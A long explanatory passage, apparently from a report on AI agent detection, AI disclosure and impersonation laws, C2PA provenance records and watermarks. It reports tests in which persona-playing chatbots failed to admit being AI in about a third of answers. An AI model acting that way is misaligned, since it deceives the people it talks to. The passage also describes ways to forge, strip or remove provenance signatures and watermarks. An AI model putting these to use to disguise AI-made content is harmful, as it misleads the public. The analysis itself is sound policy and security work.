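An attacker can also use a model once to pass the test and a script for everything afterwards. If one pass allows 1,000 requests, the attacker uses fewer than two tokens per request on average. Xu and Li acknowledge this and suggest limiting what each pass allows, though the more frequent tests would also burden honest agents.

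A less obvious gap in their proposed scoring rule is that a signed script would get the top score without using a model. The rule gives the full 100 points to any visitor that passes a challenge or presents a verified agent declaration, such as a signed request. Yet they argue elsewhere in the paper that a script can use an authenticated agent identity.

A time limit can expose some people who pose as AI agents. A fraudster who types the replies by hand would need several minutes to read an 800-word report, so they would fail a test that allowed ten seconds. But they could paste the report into a chatbot and copy out the answer. The test would then correctly detect that a model took part, even though a human still controlled the conversation.

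### Recognising agents by their traffic

A website can also watch how visitors behave without setting them a task. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to a test shop, where visitors had to put products in a basket. Twelve people made 72 of the visits, scripts made 432 and AI agents made 216. Some scripts were designed to imitate humans or agents. Four statistical classifiers classified the visits using 40 features, including clicks, scrolling, timing and window size.

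On average, the classifiers labelled 95.8% of the test visits correctly, and none confused a person with a machine. The best made no mistakes in 600 visits, and the two weakest each mistook more than 45 scripts for agents.

That last result comes from only four people, who made 24 visits in total, because the study used the other eight of its twelve participants to train the classifiers. A person's visits tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is closer to four observations than to 24. A classifier that failed on half of all people would still have a one in 16 chance of getting all four right. The participants also came from a single institute, so the study can't show how often the method would mistake an elderly shopper or someone using a screen reader for a machine.

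The data include more visits by software than by people, but the software varied little. The test used new shopping tasks, but the classifiers had been trained on visits by the same scripts and agents, and all three agents ran on models from one OpenAI family. The result therefore supports only the claim that a website can recognise known software doing an unfamiliar task. Before blocking visitors on this basis, a shop would need results from software the classifier was not trained on, and from far more people.

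## Laws against AI passing as a person, a professional or an official

If neither a receptionist nor a classifier can reliably tell whether a caller is human, a legislature can require someone on the caller's end to disclose it. These duties differ in who must disclose, to whom, when and in what form, and in what triggers the duty.

What triggers a disclosure law matters most, because it determines what a regulator has to prove. Some laws apply only to people who intend to mislead, so they don't cover a company that never considered whether its AI might pass as human. Others apply when a reasonable person would have taken the AI for a human, so they cover more systems as AI voices improve, without amendment. Some require a truthful answer only when a person asks, which spares most people a notice but protects only those who already have doubts. The broadest laws apply to any interaction,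 so a regulator need only show that the system was AI and gave no notice.

| Law | Who must disclose | Trigger | Time and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001, in force since July 2019 | Anyone using a bot online with people in California | Intent to deceive in order to make a sale or sway a vote | Clear and conspicuous, no set time |
| Utah's AI law of 2024, as amended in 2025 | Businesses dealing with consumers | A clear question from the consumer | In reply to the question |
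| Maine's chatbot law of 2025 | Anyone using a chatbot in trade with consumers | A reasonable consumer might be misled | Clear and conspicuous |
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Any interaction with a companion | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours |
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | A reasonable person would be misled | Clear and conspicuous |
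| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), in force since August 2026 | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | Any direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | By the first interaction, clear and accessible |

Utah's law requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with an AI when the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous" request. Asking a shop's phone agent whether it is human triggers this duty, but remarking that it sounds odd probably doesn't. Licensed professionals in Utah must disclose AI use unprompted in high-risk interactions, such as when an AI gives personal medical advice. Maine's law requires disclosure whenever a chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, whether or not the consumer asks.

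### California's narrow bot law

Section 17941 of California's *Business and Professions Code*, the central provision of SB 1001, bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the bot's user also intends to deceive the person "about the content of the communication" in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Disclosing the bot is a complete defence.

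The condition about content makes the law much narrower. Suppose a shop's chatbot calls itself Emma, claims to be a student with a weekend job and describes a kettle accurately. The shop could argue that it didn't break section 17941 because the chatbot deceived the customer about what it is, but not about the kettle. A prosecutor could reply that the false identity is itself content, and the wording of the law doesn't settle the point.

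California's bot law dates from a time when legislators worried mainly about fake social media accounts. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions are all or almost all "not the result of a person". Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example. Online platforms that only host bots are exempt. Deceived people can't sue under the law itself, though Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggests that they or regulators might try California's unfair competition law.

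A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have removed most of these limits. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), the bill would have required bots to disclose their identity before interacting with anyone, to answer questions about it truthfully and not to misrepresent themselves as human. A committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, so it did not become law that year.

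California's SB 243 covers only companion chatbots. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) describes these as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service or business operations. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). This makes SB 243's enforcement much stronger than SB 1001's, because harmed users don't have to persuade a public official to act.

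In December 2026, an ordinary company in California can still let customers mistake its chatbot for an employee, provided it doesn't deceive them about what it is selling. A law that takes effect in 2027 will require large businesses to disclose AI chatbots, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026).

Other US states have acted quickly. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026. Their list doesn't include Utah or Maine, so the number of states with some duty to disclose AI is higher. Some of these laws have yet to take effect, including Oregon's and Washington's, which start on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

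### Article 50(1) after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's rule is broader. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty has applied to both old and new systems since 2 August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, did not delay this duty. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. But the text from the Council of the European Union (2026) changes Article 50 only by replacing paragraph 7, which concerns codes of practice. The grace period that ended on 2 December applied to a separate duty to mark generated content.

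The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets Article 50. They don't bind the courts, but regulators will probably follow them. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A hospital that builds its own telephone agent is therefore a provider. If it rents a finished agent from a software company, the company is the provider and the hospital is a deployer, which has no duty under Article 50(1).

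This seems a weak point, because the hospital writes the agent's instructions and may tell it to call itself Carla. The Commission answers that providers must keep people informed throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. To comply, a software company would have to build in a disclosure that its customers can't switch off.

The notice must be easy to notice and understand. The Commission rejects several forms of disclosure as insufficient on their own:

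- a sentence in the terms and conditions;
- a watermark that people can't perceive;
- a vague word such as "assistant";
- a general banner saying that a website's services use AI;
- a distinctive tone at the start of a phone call, with no spoken explanation.

One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. In riskier settings, including health advice and AI companions, the system will probably also have to give reminders. It must disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, and whenever the conversation suggests the person is confused. This rule does much better than Utah's law at covering Ana's remark that the agent sounds odd.

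Article 50(1) exempts interactions that are obviously with AI. The European Commission would limit this exemption to cases where an average member of the likely audience has "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not. Police may also use undercover AI agents where a law authorises them, though an AI hotline for reporting crimes must disclose that it is AI.

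Human involvement doesn't necessarily remove the duty to disclose AI. If an employee reads and sends an AI-drafted reply, the customer is interacting with the employee. But a company can't avoid disclosure just because an employee could have intervened.

The Commission expects AI agents to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. If Ana's agent phones a clinic to book an appointment, it should say that it is an AI and that it is acting for Ana. Her name would help the receptionist, but a duty to give it is hard to find in Article 50(1), which requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. A provider could reasonably challenge that duty in court. The clinic also couldn't confirm the name from the call alone, since an agent can claim to act for Ana without her authorization.

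The Commission recognises that a provider can't always predict whom an agent will meet. For example, an agent built to compare kettles may end up chatting with a shop employee. When the provider can't predict this, it should design and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever the agent is reasonably likely to encounter a person.

### Titles, licences and public office

The laws above cover AI passing as human. An AI caller can comply with all of them and still lie about having professional or official status, for example by introducing itself as an AI run by the tax office. Older laws already ban people from posing as doctors or officials, and legislators have begun to extend them to AI.

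California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, bans terms, letters and phrases in an AI system's advertising or functions that falsely suggest a licensed health professional is operating it, according to Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms* (2025). The ban applies to whoever develops or deploys the system, so a company can't defend itself by arguing that software can't hold a licence. The boards that license doctors, nurses and other professionals enforce the law and can seek court orders. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that calls itself "Dr Smith" in 1,000 conversations could produce 1,000 violations.

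Lawyers disagree on how far the ban on implied licences extends. In *The AI Doctor Is Out*, Epstein Becker Green reads it as covering subtle cues, including professional vocabulary and conversational tone. Including tone is a stretch, because the ban concerns terms, letters and phrases. If tone were enough, a medical chatbot could hardly give competent advice without risking a violation. An agent introduced as "your AI nurse" is a closer case, because "AI" makes clear that no human nurse is speaking, but a patient might still think that one supervises the answers.

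AB 489 was also much easier to pass than AB 410. An analysis for the California Assembly recorded no opposition to AB 489 and a 17–0 vote in an earlier committee. Few companies want to defend a chatbot that poses as a doctor, whereas a general duty to identify bots affects every company with a chatbot.

Since April 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) impersonation rule has banned posing as a government body, a business or an officer of either, and falsely claiming to be affiliated with them. The deception must be material, meaning likely to affect what people do, and must occur in or affect commerce. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it applies to a cloned voice just as it does to a forged letter. It allows the FTC to seek refunds for victims and civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

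The rule would cover a data thief who poses as a hospital to obtain records for sale. It doesn't cover impersonation of private individuals, such as the false sister who phones Ana's clinic, although the FTC proposed adding this in February 2024. The rule may also not cover the impostor who imitated Marco Rubio's voice, since contacting foreign ministers isn't obviously commerce. The federal crime of pretending to be a US official and acting as one fits that case better, and it carries up to three years in prison.

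### The nurse who wasn't

Suppose a hospital's AI agent phones Ana two days after her operation. In a warm, human-sounding voice, it says it's Carla from the surgical ward and asks whether Ana is taking her tablets. It never calls itself a nurse or mentions AI. Ana assumes Carla is a nurse and tells her about a drinking problem that she has hidden from her family.

Even if Ana lives in California, SB 1001 doesn't help her, because the hospital isn't selling anything or seeking a vote, and its questions about the tablets are genuine. For this reason, Schwartz (2019) expected the law to leave bots that provide a public service largely unaffected. A telephone call also may not count as "online", which the law defines in terms of public websites and applications. SB 243 doesn't apply either, assuming the agent only makes the hospital's follow-up calls.

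Under AB 489, the outcome depends on how the agent words its introduction. Calling itself "Nurse Carla" would almost certainly violate the law. "Carla from the surgical ward" is probably lawful, because a receptionist could introduce herself the same way. On Epstein Becker Green's broader reading, though, the professional questions and reassuring tone might be enough to imply a licence, and the nursing board could at least investigate.

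If Ana lives in the EU, the call breaches Article 50(1) from its first sentence, because an AI system is interacting with her directly without telling her that it is an AI, and this would not be obvious to a patient. Nobody has to prove that the hospital meant to deceive her. The software company is in breach if the hospital rents the agent, and the hospital is in breach if it built the agent itself.

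| What the agent does | SB 1001 | AB 489 | Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets Ana assume that Carla is a nurse | No breach | Probably no breach | Breach |
| Calls itself "Nurse Carla" | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Lies that Ana needs a paid scan | Breach if a phone call counts as online | Depends on the words used | Breach |
| Introduces itself as the hospital's AI assistant | No breach | No breach | Complies |

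Another California law, AB 3030, does cover the call, and it protects this patient better than the state's better-known bot law. It requires certain communications with patients to carry a disclaimer that generative AI produced them and instructions for reaching a human, according to the California Legislature's *Health care professions*. The law has applied since January 2025 to clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to communicate clinical information. In a phone call, the agent must give the disclaimer at the start and the end. Appointment reminders are exempt, so the hospital could lawfully have omitted the disclaimer if Carla had phoned only to arrange a check-up.

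### Whether chatbots admit to being AI

A duty to answer truthfully when asked works only if the AI tells the truth. Diep's tests, described earlier, suggest that many models with a human persona wouldn't do so without further training. Even when also told to answer honestly about their nature, they disclosed that they were AI in only 66.6% of answers.

A hospital that wanted to comply with little effort would write roughly that instruction. At that rate, about one answer in three would still fail to disclose. If Carla made 3,000 calls and each patient asked one such question, about 1,000 answers would leave the false impression uncorrected.

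Most of Diep's questions were about expertise. Under Utah's law, a question about medical training might not be a clear request to know whether the speaker is human, so an evasive answer could be lawful. Under the European Commission's reading of Article 50(1), the system should disclose, because someone who asks a chatbot about its surgical residency is evidently confused. The European duty is much harder for a model to satisfy because the model has to detect a mistaken belief that the user has not stated.

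These tests don't show how often commercial chatbots lie in normal use, because a company can add its own training and filters. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, Claude may play a persona with another name but should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A company can also play a recorded notice at the start of each call, so that disclosure doesn't depend on the model or its persona.

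Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of default disclosure for 21 of 30 agents as of December 2025, seven months before the European duty in Article 50(1) applied. Some developers may disclose by default without publicising it. The test of Article 50(1) will be whether the number of agents with no documented practice falls.

### Who enforces these duties

Breaches of Article 50(1) can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). National market surveillance authorities handle most cases, and anyone can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the largest developers' chatbots. A national authority would more likely supervise the hospital's rented phone agent.

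The best-known American penalty for using AI to pose as an official relied on an older rule against falsifying caller ID. In January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged robocalls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a former state party leader, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

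The FTC also used ordinary consumer law against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The FTC brought five cases under its impersonation rule in the rule's first year, including cases against student-debt firms accused of pretending to be affiliated with the Department of Education.

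These cases all concern conduct that was unlawful before chatbots became common, so the regulators didn't need a duty to disclose AI. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether such a duty will change behaviour. It would not have added much against Kramer, because disclosing that the "Biden" voice was a recording would have defeated the impersonation. The duty is more useful against companies like the hospital, which do nothing wrong apart from failing to disclose their use of AI.

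### Free speech and anonymity

Critics of US disclosure duties cite the First Amendment. It usually bars the government from forcing people to say things, and the Supreme Court held in 1995 that it protects the distribution of anonymous campaign leaflets. A person who runs a satirical or political bot is also speaking through it.

The risk to human speakers is probably more serious. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an early version of SB 1001 that would have required platforms to investigate suspected bots. People could have reported an anonymous human critic as a bot, forcing the critic to prove their identity or lose the account. Legislators dropped that requirement, and the final law exempts platforms. A personhood credential would let the critic prove they were human without giving a name, but only if one were available and the platform accepted it.

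A short factual notice in a commercial setting is much easier to defend. American courts often let states require factual statements that prevent consumers from being misled, and "I am an AI" doesn't reveal who operates the bot. A US state would face stronger objections if it copied the Commission's expectation that agents also name their principal. Ana might have good reason to withhold her name when her agent is only asking a clinic's receptionist whether the clinic treats addiction.

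### Notices that people ignore

Most people click past cookie banners, and they may soon do the same with AI notices. The European Commission mentions this problem, which designers call banner blindness, and advises providers to keep notices proportionate. This advice is sensible, but it conflicts with the trend towards repeated reminders. New York and Washington both require reminders every three hours, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

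The objection is stronger for companion chatbots than for phone calls. Someone who talks to a companion every evening already knows it's software, so a ninth reminder gives them no new information. Ana doesn't know that Carla is software, and she would learn it from one spoken sentence at the start of the call, before she mentions her drinking. An answer to a direct question is also hard to ignore, because the person has just asked for it.

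### Fraudsters don't comply

Requiring an AI to identify itself as one won't deter a criminal who is willing to use it to steal medical records. The cost falls on honest companies, which must redesign their systems and may lose customers.

Disclosure could slightly help criminals. Suppose patients receive 1,000 calls, of which 900 come from honest humans, 90 from honest AI agents and 10 from fraudulent AI agents. With no disclosure, 10% of the callers are AI and 1% are frauds. If every honest agent identifies itself, only 10 of the remaining 910 callers are AI, about 1.1%, and all 10 are frauds. A patient who hears no notice then has more reason to believe the caller is human, although the caller is slightly more likely to be a fraud.

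The same figures also support the disclosure duty. In this example, only 10% of the AI voices a patient recognises are fraudulent before the duty applies, whereas afterwards any AI that hasn't identified itself is fraudulent. But the patient still has to recognise that the voice is AI, which listeners do poorly.

I would expect most of the benefit to come from honest calls, where 90 patients learn what they are talking to.

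### A duty that outsiders can't check

A regulator can phone a known company's agent, ask whether it is human and record the answer. This works well for hospitals and shops, which publish their numbers and keep records that a regulator can demand, but badly for unknown callers. If an unknown caller doesn't disclose that it is AI, the regulator first has to show that it was, and a recording may not be enough to settle that.

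A claim to be an AI is no easier to check than a claim to be human. A fraudster can say she is the hospital's AI assistant, perhaps because patients expect such calls and feel less embarrassed answering a machine. Her statement has the form that Article 50(1) requires, but nothing connects it to the hospital.

The European Commission therefore suggests that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible. One example it gives is the EU's digital identity wallets, which could store signed statements of an agent's identity and permissions. A clinic's software could then check whom an agent represents, much as it checks a delegation. Ana's telephone can't yet do this for a voice call. American phone companies sign some caller numbers to make them harder to fake, but the signature covers only the number and doesn't show whether a person, a recording or an AI agent is speaking.

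Signed disclosure would also cover only agents whose operators want to comply. A regulator could verify that Carla belongs to the hospital, but an unsigned caller might be a human nurse, an old phone system or an undisclosed AI agent. To prove a breach, the regulator would still need evidence from inside the operation, such as software logs, payment records for a voice service or employee testimony.

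## Marking content with its origin

A patient who doubts a phone call can ring the hospital back, but someone who doubts a photograph usually can't check with its sender, because the file may have passed through dozens of accounts. Suppose a newspaper publishes a photographer's picture of a bombed hospital in Boronia, the invented country from the emblem example. A week later, a reader finds a copy on a social network, where someone has commented that it is AI-generated. The photographer's name is in the corner, but anyone could have typed it, so the reader needs evidence of origin that travels with the file.

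The main standard for marking content with its origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. Software that follows the standard attaches a provenance record to a file, which is signed data about the file's origin and edits. C2PA's technical term for this record is "manifest", and its public name is "Content Credentials". The latest version, 2.4, dates from April 2026.

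### Inside a provenance record

In its technical specification, C2PA (2026) gives the example of a photograph from a camera that supports the standard. Simplified, the record looks like this:

```
ASSERTIONS
  c2pa.metadata          camera details, GPS position
  c2pa.thumbnail.claim   small copy of the picture
  c2pa.hash.data         hash of the picture: 8c1f...
CLAIM
  a reference to each assertion, with its hash
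CLAIM SIGNATURE
  the camera's signature on the claim, with its certificate
```

Assertions are statements about the file. The third one is a hash that ties the record to this particular picture, because changing a single pixel would change the hash. C2PA calls this a hard binding. The hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the record, since a record can't contain a hash of itself.

The camera signs only the claim, but this protects everything the claim refers to. If someone edits the GPS position, the hash of that assertion no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also change the claim to match, the signature check fails. The reader's software, which C2PA calls a validator, checks the signature, then the assertions, then the picture.

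The validator also has to check whether the signer can be trusted. C2PA maintains a Trust List of authorities that issue certificates to cameras and programs. If the signer's certificate doesn't trace back to one of them, the record may be intact, but the validator can't confirm who made it.

A second list covers time-stamping authorities, which confirm that a signature existed at a certain time. Their timestamps are meant to keep photographs verifiable after the camera's certificate expires, by showing that the camera signed the picture while the certificate was still valid.

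### From camera to newspaper to social network

The photographer crops the picture before sending it to the newspaper. The crop changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard therefore writes a new record, with a new hash and an entry for the crop, and includes the camera's record as an "ingredient". If the photographer combines several pictures, each becomes an ingredient, and the records form a family tree.

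The cropped file doesn't contain the original pixels, so the reader can't recompute the camera's hash. Under C2PA, the program checks the original when the photographer imports it and stores the result in the new record. The reader can still verify the camera's signature, but has to trust the program's check that the signature belonged to this picture.

| Stage | What happens to the record | What the next person can check |
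|---|---|---|
| Camera | The camera creates and signs it | The picture matches the camera's record |
| Editing program | The program checks the camera's record, includes it and signs a new one | The cropped picture matches the program's record |
| Newspaper | The publishing system resizes the picture and signs a third record | The published picture matches the newspaper's record |
| Social network | The network re-encodes the picture and often discards the record | Nothing, unless the network kept or displayed the record |
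| Screenshot | The phone creates a new file without a record | Nothing |

If the photographer crops the picture in an older program, the check will fail even though the edit was harmless. The newspaper can fix this by opening the file in a program that supports the standard and signing it again. According to C2PA, the new signer also implicitly vouches for the crop, so the newspaper should look carefully at the file before signing.

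The newspaper's signature is useful only if validators recognise the newspaper. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, maintains a list of verified publishers for this purpose, and France Télévisions already signs its daily news content (IPTC, 2025).

The record is most likely to disappear on social networks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip it. Networks may have harmless reasons for this, since compressing pictures saves space and removing hidden data stops users from accidentally publishing where they live. As a result, a validator often can't distinguish a copy of a genuine news photograph from a picture that never had a record. C2PA answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, but while records are still rare, a missing one is very weak evidence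 of fakery.

### The camera's signature and the author's name

The signature in the example identifies a camera, so anyone who steals it can take pictures with valid records. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that since version 2.0 the standard has concentrated on machines, meaning the device, program or service that signs. It separates "created" assertions, which the signer makes itself, from "gathered" ones, which it collects from elsewhere and doesn't vouch for. If the photographer types a name into the editing program, the program can include it as a gathered assertion, but the program's signature doesn't show that the name is true.

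For people and organisations, C2PA recommends a separate specification by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). Suppose an aid agency has staff at the bombed hospital and wants to vouch for the photograph. Under CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, the agency signs a list of the record's assertions with its own key, and its signature goes into the record as another assertion. The list includes the photograph's hash, so nobody can move the signature to another photograph. The record then contains two signals, one from the agency and one from the device or program.

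The agency can use its own certificate or go through an intermediary that checks its identity. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, lists the evidence an intermediary can use, including verified websites, official documents, professional accreditations and affiliations. A doctor could therefore attach proof of accreditation to a health advice video, to show professional status as well as identity. But viewers would have to trust the intermediary's check, because the medical regulator may not have been involved.

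An identity assertion shows that the agency vouches for the listed statements, but not that its staff took the picture or saw what it depicts. Look-alike names are a problem here too. A forger who fakes a video of the agency announcing a food delivery will also leave the signature out. Viewers would notice that it was missing only if they knew that the agency signs all its videos and were watching somewhere that displays signatures.

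Naming the author is optional, which matters for photographers whom a record could endanger.

### Watermarks as a route back to a lost record

When a network has stripped the record from a picture, the picture itself can still provide a link to a copy of the record stored elsewhere. C2PA calls this link a soft binding and allows it to be either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that can encode an identifier. For a fingerprint, software adds nothing to the picture but calculates a value from its visible features and searches a database for a close match.

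In the Boronian case, the newspaper could watermark the photograph with an identifier and store the photograph's signed record in an online repository. The reader's software would find the identifier in the copy on the social network and use it to retrieve the record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends this combination because a watermark holds much less information than a signed record but can survive conversions that destroy the record.

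The network has re-encoded the picture, so the copy no longer matches the original hash in the retrieved record. The reader would have to compare the copy with the record's thumbnail, and could easily miss a small but important change.

AI developers also use watermarks on their own to show that a picture, recording or text came from their models. A detector looks for the watermark's pattern and doesn't need a separate record.

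### A watermark in 200 words

Text is harder to mark than pictures. Goedecke (2026) points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that a picture contains noise that people can't see, whereas almost any change to a sentence is visible. Developers therefore put the signal in the model's choice among acceptable words.

In a simple text watermark, software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half before the model picks each word. The software then makes the model more likely to pick a green word. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count the green words. In text without the watermark, about half the words are green by chance; the watermark might raise this to 60%.

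For a passage of 200 words, the detector can keep false alarms to about 1% by requiring at least 117 green words.

| Text | Expected green words | Chance of at least 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a watermark | 100 | 1% |
| With a watermark | 120 | 69% |
| With a watermark, after someone changes a quarter of the words | 111 | 23% |

Editing weakens the watermark so much because each word's colour depends on the word before it. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only about 56% of neighbouring pairs (0.75 × 0.75) stay unchanged. Longer passages are easier to detect: with 400 words and the same rate of false alarms, the detector finds about 95% of unedited watermarked passages.

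OpenAI's real figures are similar. In October 2026 the company announced a text watermark called textGrain, and *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports its test results. With a 1% false-alarm target, the detector found about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did much worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

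These rates might be good enough for a researcher estimating how much of a website's text came from ChatGPT, but a positive result is poor evidence against an individual. Such a detector would wrongly flag about ten of every 1,000 essays that university students had written themselves. OpenAI gives the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing false alarms and missed watermarks, so ordinary readers can't use this watermark yet.

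### An AI-generated pug with a Nikon signature

An attacker can also try to make a false picture appear to come from a trusted camera. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera with a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack found a way to misuse the signing feature.

The Nikon Z6 III can merge several exposures into one picture. Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes how Horshack copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6 III's memory card and merged it with a neutral frame, such as a black one. The Z6 III signed the result as its own photograph. Horshack then converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's raw format and got that signed too. The signed image was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve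 the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Horshack didn't have to break the cryptography, because the camera's software let him merge in a picture that its sensor hadn't taken.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to its notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. But PetaPixel reports that this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon later revoked every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* confirms. Honest photographers presumably lost their records too, since a signature doesn't show whether someone used the trick.

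The revocation didn't fully work. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates it to November 2025, but when the researchers tested a forged picture months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy, since an online check can reveal to the certificate authority what someone is looking at. The paper recommends downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which reveal less, but the C2PA standard forbids them.

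Their study, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, found further weaknesses:

- The camera's signature doesn't cover the timestamp, so an attacker can replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stored the GPS position in a part of the file that the hash leaves out. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning.
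- A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

The first two weaknesses are worrying because much misinformation consists of real pictures with a false date or place. Someone could take a photograph of a hospital bombed in an earlier war, change its timestamp and location, and present it as evidence from a current war. The third weakness contradicts C2PA's statement that a photograph's record would remain valid indefinitely.

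C2PA runs a programme that certifies cameras, programs and validators. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* presents it as a guarantee that products behave consistently. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification rests largely on what companies report about themselves, and that certified validators gave contradictory results in their tests. The tests are better evidence of how products behave than the programme's own description. C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

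An attacker without access to a trusted key can remove the genuine provenance record from a piece of content and attach one with altered assertions, signed with their own key. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) lists this among the known attacks. If a newspaper signed the original record, a careful reader would notice that its name is missing from the new signature, but a reader who sees only a badge might not.

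### Forging and erasing watermarks

An attacker who forges a watermark adds a valid mark to content that shouldn't have one. The aim may be to blame an AI company for a harmful picture, or to discredit a real photograph. In the Boronian case, the army that bombed the hospital could add an AI company's watermark to the photograph and invite people to run it through the company's detector. The detector would correctly find the mark, and the public might conclude that the bombing never happened.

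Researchers have shown that such forgery is practical. Image generators typically start from random noise, and some watermarks are patterns in that noise. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes a form of replay called "reprompting", in which the attacker recovers the pattern from one marked picture and generates a different picture that inherits it. *Reject and Report* (2026) found that one scheme accepted up to 46% of such forgeries on a standard set of test pictures. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes an attack that also needs only one marked picture and can either copy the mark onto an existing photograph or remove it.

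*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) shows that a watermark can be removed even more simply, by adding a second one. This works because a program that hides one pattern in a picture tends to disturb any pattern already there. The attack automatically chooses the most effective second watermark using a tool that is 87.8% to 95.3% accurate, but those figures don't measure how often the attack succeeds.

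Protecting a watermark against removal can make it easier to forge. A detector calculates a score and reports a watermark if the score exceeds a threshold. Removal lowers the score, and forgery raises it. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) notes that a lower threshold therefore catches more damaged watermarks but also accepts more forged ones.

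Using a signed record and a watermark together is safer than using either alone, though the two can contradict each other. For example, a picture might have a validly signed record from a photo editor that doesn't mention AI, but also a watermark from an image generator. Someone may have run an AI picture through the editor to hide its origin, or forged the watermark. The contradiction gives an investigator good reason to look further, but doesn't show which of these happened.

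### Who attaches records and who shows them

Camera makers and AI developers have made the most progress. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support the C2PA standard in October 2023, and Sony, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI have joined C2PA's steering committee. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard, though this doesn't show how many pictures reach the public with a record attached.

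OpenAI attaches C2PA records to images from its models and, since May 2026, has also added Google's SynthID watermark. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for both. Google opened its own detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector covers four companies, according to Rijo (2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Finding no watermark therefore doesn't show that a person made the picture, which could have come from another company's model or from a freely available model whose user switched the watermark off.

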